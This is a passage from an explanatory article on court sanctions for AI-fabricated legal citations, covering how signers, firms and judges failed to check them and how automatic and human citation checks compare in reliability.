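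Cooper had already changed his practice. He says he now checks each citation personally, runs a Westlaw program that compares quotations and citations with their sources, or does both. The program might have caught the invented quotations. It is less clear that it would have caught the citation to *Flexuspine v. Globus Medical*, because the brief did not quote the decision but used it to support a point that it does not support. Cooper has also promised not to sign another firm's brief without a full citation check.

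Overstock pointed out the errors in its next brief in July 2025, and eight days later Lexos's lawyers asked to file a corrected version. The list of filings contained no mention of misconduct, so Robinson did not learn of it until she began work on the motions months later. In December she let Lexos delete the false material but not replace it, which left the brief without any authority on the specific question in dispute. Overstock won in March 2026 because Lexos's theory of infringement did not fit the court's reading of the patents, according to Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc*. That doesn't show that Lexos lost because of the false citations.

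### Local counsel and the last-minute draft

Out-of-state lawyers often need a member of the court's own bar to sign and file for them. In Kansas they can't file electronically without one. Robinson wrote that a local lawyer's signature gives a filing a presumption of legitimacy, so the court relies most on the local lawyer, who may have worked on the draft less than the others did.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in a similar case. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that the judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

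Cooper could have said the same, since he received his drafts on the day of the deadline and apologised, but he still paid $1,000. Both courts found that the local lawyer had broken the rules, so they disagreed about the punishment. Judges have wide discretion over punishment, and two cases are too few to show that federal courts differ on the duty itself.

A local lawyer who receives a long brief in the afternoon can't read every cited case by midnight, but can ask for an extension, check the citations that matter most, or refuse to sign. It is reasonable to argue for leniency because the lawyers who caused the delay are more to blame. But if late delivery reliably excused local counsel, both they and the lawyers who send the drafts would have less reason to make sure drafts arrive early.

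In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, a Pennsylvania case decided in January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney wrote that members of the local bar swear to ensure that out-of-town lawyers fully comply with the court's rules (Kearney, 2026). A filing in the case contained at least eight invented citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Kearney ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson.

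### Partners who each trusted the other to check

Colleagues in one firm can also leave citations unchecked. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the large firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 the prisoner's lawyers pointed out five false citations in two of the firm's routine motions.

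William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, the partners Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves added citations from ChatGPT without checking them and sent the drafts back. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing in the additions, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations that either partner had added.

Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He had concentrated on the facts and the headings because Reeves had already reviewed the draft. Lunsford also said he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's citations, since the group understood that whoever added a citation was responsible for it.

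The group's review was designed for drafts that junior lawyers wrote and partners then read. When a partner added a citation, the draft went back to someone who by custom left such additions alone. Lunsford said supervisors rarely added authorities at this stage, so the group had few chances to notice the gap. He also said that he and Reeves usually took additional authorities from earlier briefs, so Cranford had some reason to suppose that a partner's citation had already been used in another case.

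His trust had usually been justified, too. After the errors came to light, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to examine the lawyers' filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Beyond the five false citations already known, they found no invented authorities and no real ones that were irrelevant to the point. If those five were the only false ones, roughly one citation in 500 was false. A lawyer who accepted colleagues' citations unchecked would almost always have been right, but could not have known from that whether the next citation was real.

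Judge Anna Manasco wrote that even a spot check would quickly have revealed the problem. That is plausible for the first motion, where Reeves had added four false authorities together, but a spot check might have missed the only false authority in the second motion.

Rule 11 doesn't cover motions about discovery, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or equivalent conduct. She found that Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford all met that test. She released two other lawyers named on the motions, an associate who had received the drafts by email but not reviewed them and a lawyer whose name was there by mistake. In Kansas, under the objective test, Kula and Joe paid $3,000 each for putting their names to a brief they had not read, though their seniority may also explain why they were treated differently from the Alabama associate.

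Manasco reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities, but did not fine them. They also had to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look well researched but be wholly wrong. Its policy already required written permission for AI research and a full check of the results. Reeves admitted that he had ignored the policy.

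Responsibility can also pass down to support staff. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger signed a brief containing fabricated quotations and blamed an oversight in a paralegal's citation check. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that his corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the citations were still misgrounded. Krebs's *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (2026) reports that the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

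### Judges who issued unchecked orders

Judges also sign other people's drafts. Law clerks, and sometimes interns, draft opinions, and in some courts the winning side drafts the order. An unchecked order can do more damage than an unchecked brief because it can take effect before either side can point out mistakes.

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named people who were not parties to the lawsuit and quoted words the law did not contain. Wingate replaced it after the state's lawyers asked about the errors. That same month, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix after a defence lawyer wrote to him about false quotations and misreported outcomes.

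Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was involved and released their letters of explanation in October. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information on the docket. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Both said a draft had gone out before the usual review.

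Wingate then required a second law clerk to review every draft opinion and order independently before it reaches him, and staff to print the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. Printing the cases should expose fabricated citations even if no one reads the pages carefully, because an opinion that doesn't exist can't be printed. It also puts the sources in front of Wingate when he signs, though he still has to read them to find a misgrounded citation.

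But the Mississippi order was filed without going through the existing review process, and adding a reviewer doesn't stop someone from skipping that process. Requiring the printed cases might prevent that, if the person who files orders refuses any that come without them. Missing printouts are easy to notice, even when an unreviewed draft looks finished.

Neals turned an oral ban on AI research and drafting into a written policy for clerks and interns. A written policy is harder to misunderstand or claim ignorance of, but it would not by itself reveal that an intern had broken it. Robinson made a similar criticism of Joe's firm in Kansas.

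In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge refused a wife's request to reopen her divorce, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order. When the wife appealed and pointed out the false citations, the lawyer filed a brief with eleven more, including one that supported a request for her to pay legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had generated the false citations but could not confirm it.

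The trial judge had signed one side's proposed order without noticing that the authorities it cited did not exist. A proposed order is written by a lawyer whose client benefits from it, so it arguably needs at least as much checking as a brief. It may get less because the judge has often already decided who wins, and the draft can look like paperwork.

Courts also rely on each side to check the other's citations. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which turned out to be nonexistent. The court did not sanction him, but it said that lawyers have to do at least a basic citation check of the cases cited against them. In the Kansas and Alabama cases and in *Leiske*, the opponent found the errors. But people who represent themselves may have no access to a legal database for checking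 citations, and when a request is unopposed, no opposing side checks it.

### How much a signer has to check

In 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, required lawyers to have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing. In a 2024 decision that Robinson quoted, another federal appeals court had already said that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on.

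The strict rule has the advantage of applying even when a lawyer suspects nothing. Cooper would have had to open *Liquid Dynamics* even though the quotation looked normal, and Cranford would have had to look up his supervisor's additions. The rule also doesn't require anyone to know whether AI wrote a passage, which three of the Alabama and Kansas signers who read the drafts did not know. It is easy to understand under pressure because a lawyer has either read the case or not.

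The cost of requiring lawyers to read cited cases before signing depends on how many of them must do it. If each of the eleven cases in the Kansas brief took half an hour, one careful reader would have needed five and a half hours. If all five signers had to read every case, they would have needed more than 27 hours in total, and their client would normally pay for that time. A firm could avoid the extra expense by naming one responsible reader and putting fewer names on the brief. Robinson's advice not to sign an unread document lends some support to this approach.

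The rule is also hard to enforce before something goes wrong, because a signature doesn't show whether the lawyer read the cases. Even a lawyer who reads a case can misunderstand it by reading too quickly.

The American Bar Association took a more flexible approach in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its guidance on generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from experience to trust it. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts might not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on some of them and found its summaries accurate.

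This makes sense for much of a lawyer's work. If AI suggests ten possible arguments and the lawyer discards nine, nobody benefits from a full check of those nine. Reading every contract in a large set could also cost more than the deal is worth. A rule requiring full checks in such cases would in effect prohibit a useful tool without making court filings safer.

The lawyer has to judge how much checking is enough, and may judge badly. Seth was using ChatGPT for legal research for the first time and, by his own account, didn't understand its limits. More experienced lawyers can make a different mistake, which is to trust a tool because it did well on a sample. A sample only indicates how reliable the tool is on average. Suppose a tool gets one citation in 100 wrong, independently of the others. A lawyer who tests 20 citations has an 82% chance of finding no errors. If she then trusts the tool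 with a brief with 40 citations, there is about a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

An average may be good enough for deciding which contracts to read closely, but not for a court filing. The ABA recognises this in its opinion and tells lawyers to review AI output, including the citations, before submitting it to a court, and to correct errors such as misstatements of law and missing controlling authority. For court filings, the two standards are therefore closer than they first appear. The Sixth Circuit is more specific about what lawyers have to do, and does not let them rely on a trusted tool or colleague.

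The opinion also covers supervisors, and Robinson quoted that part when she sanctioned Joe. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them, and training can cover the tools' limits. Butler Snow had done much of this, and Manasco released the firm for that reason. But a firm can meet this duty and still file false citations, so judging it by its policies does not establish whether anyone read the cases.

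### Have sanctions changed what lawyers do?

Manasco thought fines had failed. Courts had mostly imposed penalties of $500 to $5,000, and she wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She also refused to treat the offence as less serious when real authorities supported the same legal points. She thought such leniency would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusion to skip checking their citations.

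Her evidence shows that fines did not stop lawyers from filing false citations. The fines may still have had an effect, because the number of cases also depends on how much lawyers use AI. To measure that effect, we would need to compare how often lawyers who had heard of the sanctions filed false citations with how often similar lawyers who had not heard of them did.

Her tougher penalties did not stop it either. The partner in *Leiske* filed his brief in January 2026, six months after her order. *'Almost At A Loss For Words'* (Perez, 2026) reports that in February a federal judge in Ohio sanctioned two lawyers for repeated false citations and called it the most egregious Rule 11 violation he had seen in 46 years on the bench. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that in June a Mississippi judge sanctioned four lawyers, from both sides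 of a contract dispute, for failing to verify authorities. The penalties included fines, removal from the case and a two-year ban on appearing in that court.

New cases fell worldwide in the middle of 2026. Sanctions may have contributed, but so may better tools or delays before decisions reach the lists. The totals can't separate these causes, because penalties varied between courts and changed over the same months as the tools did.

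The evidence of change is better for the lawyers who were caught. Cooper described specific new habits under oath. Butler Snow said it would check every authority for existence, accuracy and relevance before filing. Both were addressing judges who were deciding on a punishment, so their statements show what the lawyers promised and, in Cooper's case, what he says he has done, but not how many errors the new checks catch.

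The signers in Kansas and Alabama already had a motive to avoid false citations, and a larger fine would only strengthen it. Most of them thought someone else had checked the citations, and Seth meant to check them himself. A penalty can help such people only if it changes what they do before they sign. Robinson's requirement that Seth and Joe file written checking procedures targets that more directly than her fines do. To learn whether it worked, someone would have to check the citations in their firms' later briefs, as Morgan Lewis did for Butler Snow.

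## Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue and other cases in which AI was used to check AI

AI review can miss cases that don't exist, though lawyers who have to write a checking procedure may be drawn to it because it is fast and doesn't get tired. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who practises alone, told a federal judge that he had put one brief through three rounds of AI review. Fourteen of the brief's 60 cited cases did not exist. After Feldman made two more filings with false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client.

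### Three rounds of AI review

The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement. Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue, and in June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the complaint. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and 8 real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. MacMull found these errors even though he was trying to get the same complaint dismissed and so had less reason than an opponent to look for flaws in the brief.

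In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla described what Feldman told her under oath. He had given up a subscription to a larger database because of its cost, so he looked for cases with Google and vLex. A bar association library offered Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he had no time to go there. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He suggested that these automated steps had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself.

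Failla did not believe most of this. She found the explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never verified them. She added that even if his account were true, he would have violated Rule 11 by citing cases without reading them. The case is weak evidence about how well vLex or Paxton AI checks citations, because the three rounds may not have happened as Feldman described.

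If the three rounds he described did take place, they must have caught very few of the invented cases, missed mostly the same ones, or added errors of their own. If each round had independently caught half of the invented cases, only one in eight would have survived. The 14 left in the brief would then mean that the draft had contained 112, nearly twice the number of cases in the finished brief.

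Software can add errors if it is allowed to edit the text it checks. If it only reports problems, it can still miss a false citation, but it can't add one to the brief.

### A false citation made of real parts

Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His response included a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* that is not in the decision. Failla searched for the words on Google and found them in a 2023 article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. Feldman said he had used NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies, to confirm that his text matched his information. If the article was among those documents, the tool could have found the words there even though the court never wrote them.

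While he waited for the hearing, Feldman submitted a reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC*, with two sets of numbers, one for an appeal and one for the lower court's decision. Neither decision exists, but each part of the citation leads to something real.

| Part of the citation | What a search for it finds |
|---|---|
| The case name | A 2013 credit-reporting case with nearly the same name but different numbers |
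| 908 F.3d 49 | A page in an appeal decision that upheld a criminal conviction |
| 44 F. Supp. 3d 1 | A decision about a federal rule on pet shops |

Feldman sent the court a screenshot of the 2013 case as proof that his citation existed. A program that accepted any match for the name or the numbers could have made the same mistake. It would have to check that the name, volume, page, court and year all belong to one decision to catch the error.

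He had meant to cite a 2021 decision of New York's highest court whose name also begins with *Himmelstein*, and he had cited it correctly in an earlier letter. He said that for this brief he had listed every citation in a spreadsheet and downloaded each case. Failla found that AI had produced the citation and that he had failed to verify it. A record of citation checks therefore needs to include something another person can inspect, such as the downloaded opinion.

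### The judgment and the fees

On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, which meant it lost without a decision on its arguments. Feldman had knowingly used flawed checking methods, refused to verify his filings and been evasive when questioned. Failla wrote that she did not object to AI itself. She found bad faith in all three filings and said the continuing pattern was a significant reason for the penalty. A lawyer who files one unchecked brief and promptly corrects it would be in a very different position.

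The penalty fell on Affable Avenue, although the opinion does not suggest that the client knew how its lawyer worked. Failla relied on the rule that a lawyer's actions bind the client. She also considered whether a lesser sanction would be enough, but her earlier warnings had not stopped the lawyer.

In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay for the work of exposing the errors. MacMull's side had asked for $43,086.59, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Failla accepted the hourly rate of $575 but cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman, a solo practitioner, had limited means. She awarded $38,877.59 in total. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that she said Feldman had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

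The cut came to $4,209, so the fees before it were $42,090, or about 73 hours of work if the lawyers charged $575 for every hour. Those hours included investigating the misconduct and preparing the fee request. Reading the brief's 46 real cases at half an hour each would have taken 23 hours, and a quick lookup should have exposed the other 14 as fake.

Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary. Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations in other people's filings. Her award gives lawyers some reason to do so, but it came almost 16 months after MacMull first wrote to Feldman.

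### Corrections that kept the error

Finding a false citation helps only if the correction is sound. In the Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more.

The clerk's check had worked, but it didn't cover the new wording. A language model asked to fix a quotation may delete it, copy the right words from the opinion, or write another plausible sentence. It can copy them reliably only if it has the opinion. A person has to open the opinion to see which of these the model did.

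In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) records that the opponents reported false citations and quotations on 27 January and that a partner filed a corrected brief the next day. The partner removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions, which made the error harder to find.

For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. Will wrote that this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

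A program can catch a false quotation by searching the opinion for the quoted words, but someone has to read the case to catch a false statement that isn't in quotation marks. The partner nevertheless told the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

In her final decision that November, Will held that a lawyer who learns of such errors must go back to the authorities and correct what the brief says about them, according to Legal 500. The partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had led training on AI, but he did not read the cases himself. He had used a tool he was testing, which the firm had not approved for general use, then left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

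Under Delaware's rule, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will made an exception for this firm because it had barred unapproved tools since 2023 and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, the entertainment company Roc Nation accused its opponents' lawyer, Blackburn, of citing AI hallucinations. He did not dispute that 17 passages he had put in quotation marks differed from the cited cases, but he called them paraphrases that faithfully stated what the courts had held. The magistrate judge rejected this defence in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations to Make Accurate Representations"* (2026). Lawyers may paraphrase, but quotation marks mean that the court used those words.

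### What software can check

Blackburn also ran a citation-checking tool on Roc Nation's filings and accused the company of 40 inaccurate quotations. In one example, the tool failed to find a quotation about a frivolous lawsuit in the Supreme Court case *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond*, but it had searched the wrong opinion. Roc Nation replied that the quotation came from *Byrne v. Nezhat*, and that it had mentioned *Bridge* only because *Bridge* later overruled *Byrne* on another point. The judge checked the quotations and citations in two of Roc Nation's motions herself.

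This false alarm shows why an automatic check has to be broken into steps, starting with a lookup in a case database. If every detail of the citation matches one record, we can be confident that the case exists, but failing to find a match is weaker evidence that it doesn't. Feldman had trouble with unreported cases and told MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations and "did not flag the inaccuracies". A checker should therefore list the citations it could not check, so that nobody assumes they passed.

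The second step is text matching, which the Default Assistant in the Stanford experiment also used on its quotations. When checking a brief, the program has to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes, but if it allows too much, it can miss serious errors. Dropping the word "not" from a 20-word quotation can reverse its meaning, yet 95% of the words still match. It is safer for the program to show every difference and let a person decide whether it matters.

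An exact comparison cannot settle whether a source supports a statement, so the usual automatic method is to give a language model both and ask it to judge. The model may well detect that a case about company money does not address directors' incentives. But its judgment is an estimate, and it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model that wrote the brief.

In a small non-legal study from 2026, an automatic judge agreed with people on 20 of 24 citations and was more lenient than they were on the other four. With so few citations, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63% to 95%. The leniency could also be chance, since four disagreements would all go in the same direction one time in eight even if the judge were equally likely to be more lenient or stricter than people.

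If the leniency is real, the 83% agreement overstates how well the judge would work as a safeguard. Suppose that people had rejected 8 of the 24 citations, and that the judge had approved 4 of those 8 but agreed with people on the rest. Agreement would still be 83%, but the judge would have missed half of the bad citations. Trained people also disagree about whether a citation supports a claim, but an automatic judge that usually errs towards approval will let through the errors it is supposed to catch.

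There is little evidence on how often legal citation checkers fail. Feldman's story gives no miss rate for the tools he named, and one false alarm in *Dixon* isn't enough to estimate how often that tool is wrong. A firm could measure a checker's miss rate by planting errors, but it would need many of them. A checker that misses 10% of false quotations still has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 in a test. If it catches all 300 in a larger test, we can be fairly confident that it misses no more than about 1% of errors like those in the test.

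The firm should report the miss rate separately for each kind of error. Invented cases are easy to plant and catch, so a test made up mostly of these would make the average miss rate look too low. The firm should also count false alarms. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of sound citations, a brief with 60 sound citations will produce about three false alarms. That is manageable, but if most alarms are false, reviewers may dismiss them without checking the citations.

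### Comparing several chatbots

People without a lawyer may not have a commercial citation checker. Some put their questions to several chatbots and compare the answers, as a 2026 study of Reddit users describes. This has some value, because if two chatbots contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be right, but perhaps not by much.

Chatbots can share mistakes because they learn from many of the same pages. For example, Feldman's response quoted an article about *Mata*, and two models trained on that article might each present its words as the court's. Chatbots that search the web may also find the same misleading page, and a false assumption in the user's question reaches every chatbot the user asks.

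Suppose that two chatbots each get one question in ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 100, and when they agree, their answer will be wrong at most about 1.2% of the time. Now suppose that half of each one's mistakes come from a shared source and appear in both. When the two agree, they will be wrong about 5.5% of the time, so the second chatbot cuts the error rate by roughly half instead of almost nine-tenths.

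The result also depends on how the user asks the second chatbot. Pasting in the first answer and asking whether it is correct suggests what the second chatbot should say. Asking it the original question is a better check, because two models are unlikely to invent the same case name and numbers by chance.

A free database such as CourtListener is much better for checking whether a case exists than even a careful comparison of chatbots' answers. Three chatbots can all identify an invented case as real. A database search doesn't depend on what they learned, and if it finds the case, the user can usually read the opinion.

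### Which checks a machine can clear alone

A program can confirm that a case exists without human help when all the details match one database record. It can also confirm a quotation's wording when it finds the exact words in that record.

A person has to read each cited source to check that it supports the claim. A language model can suggest which citations to read first, but its approval of a citation is not a good reason to skip it. A person also has to decide whether the rule still holds and whether an opposing authority is missing.

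Lawyers who file in court have less freedom to rely on automatic clearance than these technical limits suggest. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, a lawyer argued that a Pennsylvania judge's order on AI had not clearly required "human verification only". The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reports that Judge Kai Scott rejected his excuses, including that he was short of time, since he could have asked for an extension. At least one of his citations was invented, so her ruling doesn't settle what would happen to a lawyer who relied on a machine check that got everything right.

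Judge Failla read Rule 11 as requiring lawyers, at a minimum, to read the cases they cite, whatever the software reports. On that view, an automatic check saves little time on citations that the lawyer reads properly, because opening the right opinion already shows that it exists. The check is more useful for finding a citation that the lawyer skipped, or one that somebody changed after the lawyer read the case.

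## A review protocol step by step, and the evidence for each step

A lawyer can read every cited case and still miss an error, because she reads with the AI's sentence in mind or never looks for cases the answer left out. The eight steps below should make both mistakes less likely. Nobody has tested the protocol as a whole. Some steps have experimental support, mostly from outside law, and others are supported only by argument.

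Suppose that landlords in an invented state have 30 days to send a departing tenant a list of deductions from her deposit, and one landlord takes 45. An AI assistant gives the tenant's lawyer this answer:

> A landlord who misses the 30-day deadline cannot keep any of the deposit (*Alder v. Finch*). The court "must award twice the sum withheld" (*Brook Homes v. Lane*). The tenant does not have to show bad faith (*Calloway v. Reed*). The 30 days run from the day she returns the keys (*Dunmore v. Pike*). She has six years to sue.

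| Step | Result in the example | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every statement next to its citation | The six-year limit has no source | Argument; mixed studies of hospital checklists |
| 2. Look up each case in an independent database | *Dunmore* does not exist | Argument; a legal test of software |
| 3. Compare each quotation with the source | *Brook Homes* says "may", not "must" | Argument only |
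| 4. Read the cited passage and write down what it holds, then reread the AI's sentence | *Calloway* does not decide the point about bad faith | Experiments elsewhere; a legal test of software |
| 5. Check later history | The limit is now three years | Argument only |
| 6. Search for contrary authority | Three searches find none | Argument; a legal test of search software |
| 7. Give the list, without the verdicts, to a second reader | She doubts *Alder*, and a joint rereading clears it | Experiments elsewhere, with mixed results |
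| 8. Record the results, and stop the filing if anything fails | Four statements go back to the drafter | Argument; an experiment elsewhere |

Only the statement with the *Alder* citation passes. The other four statements go back to the first step after the drafter corrects them, because a correction can contain a new error, as it did in the Louisiana case.

### Listing the statements and looking up the cases

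The list shows which sentences have no citation. A reviewer who checks an answer link by link has no reason to check the six-year limit, because it has no link.

The list is also a checklist, and the best-known research on checklists comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals adopted a safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had pushed hospitals to adopt one, and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other changes may have affected the results. The results may differ partly because a team can tick the boxes without doing the checks. A citation checklist should therefore require something that the reviewer can get only from the source, such as the page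 and a sentence on what the court held. The Stanford experiment can't show whether a checklist helps, because both groups of students had one.

The database in the second step should be independent of the assistant that wrote the answer. If *Dunmore* isn't in CourtListener, the reviewer tries another database before rejecting it. AI can do some of this checking, but it raises many false alarms. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors deliberately added. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search in several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors.

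Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of warnings that are right), was 55.0%. If the researchers calculated F1 and recall from the same totals, its precision was about 41%, so more than half of its warnings were false. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt. A plain lookup should do much better on invented cases because it only has to match a record. Liu and colleagues point out that AI systems without access to a commercial legal database are at a disadvantage.

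Small differences matter in the third step, even though it is mechanical. Five of the six words quoted from *Brook Homes* are correct, but the wrong one turns a power into a duty. None of the sources described so far measures how many misquotations people miss when comparing two texts.

### Reading the source before rereading the AI's sentence

A reviewer can read the right case and still miss a wrong citation if they don't check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered some real citations from court opinions and briefs. When Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one, 14 configurations of AI models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number within the same case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. The models were given the text of the wrong page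 but tended to accept it because it dealt with the right topic.

The models that caught more of these errors often also rejected more sound citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but flagged 35% of the sound citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. Telling the models explicitly to check the cited page raised both the share of wrong pages they caught and the share of sound citations they flagged. Some of the altered citations may not have been errors, since another page in the same case can support the same claim. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 88% of a small sample from opinions and 84% of one from briefs.

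Verma tested only models, and newer ones have come out since. But a tired lawyer can also accept a passage because it is about the right subject. The *Calloway* opinion discusses bad faith at length, so she would probably accept it after a quick look. If she first has to write down what the passage holds, she might write, "The tenant argues that bad faith is unnecessary. The court doesn't decide." She can then see that the AI's sentence goes beyond the passage.

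Research on making people decide before they see an AI's answer gives this step some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a firm can expect complaints. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

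Later tests are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. Recording an answer first did not slow their work, though.

People also abandon good first decisions when a machine disagrees. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a drone warfare simulation in which participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy fighters, then heard a robot's opinion. Their first answers were mostly right. The robot's opinions were random, yet participants changed their minds most of the time when it disagreed.

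In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer each question alone before seeing an AI's advice. They tested three ways of presenting that advice, one of which included a disclaimer. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such experiments, all three reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on it.

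A legal reviewer can settle the disagreement by checking the passage, which most of these participants couldn't do. Those in the drone simulation had only their memory of an image. A written note of the holding also makes it harder for the reviewer to shift from "doesn't decide" to "holds" while rereading.

But a reviewer who compiled the list has already seen the AI's sentences, so she isn't really deciding first. To follow the experiments more closely, a firm could have a colleague compile the list and give her only the case, the page and a neutral question, such as "What does this passage decide about bad faith?" The colleague can also link each question to its page.

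### Later law and missing cases

To check later history, the reviewer runs *Alder* through a citator and reads the current version of any statute involved. The time limit takes more work because the answer gives no source for it, so the reviewer has to find the statute herself before she can see that the legislature shortened the period. The reason for this step is that law changes. The experiments described so far did not measure how often reviewers miss such changes.

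To find contrary authority, the reviewer should search for the opposite of what the answer says, such as cases in which a landlord sent the list late and still kept the deposit. A single search isn't enough, because it can miss many of the relevant documents. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) had law students and a paralegal answer 532 questions on Canadian law, then tested 46 search configurations on the same questions. With one of the best configurations, the first ten results contained on average 46% of the documents that the human answers relied on, and the first 25 contained 63%.

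Zhao and colleagues stress that a search can miss some relevant cases and still provide enough for a sound answer. That is less reassuring when the reviewer is checking for a contrary case, because a single one can defeat the argument. Some search results also shared words with the question but involved a different situation. For a question about an ex-partner who kept entering someone's home, two systems returned a case about police entering a murder suspect's home.

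If each search had an independent 50% chance of finding a contrary case, all three searches would miss it 12.5% of the time. Searches of the same database with similar words aren't independent, so the real chance of missing it would be higher. The reviewer should vary the wording and, if possible, the database. In the example, three searches found nothing. The reviewer should record "none found" with the search terms, so that the second reader can try others.

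### A second reader who has not seen the verdicts

Suppose that each of two readers misses 30% of wrong citations. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

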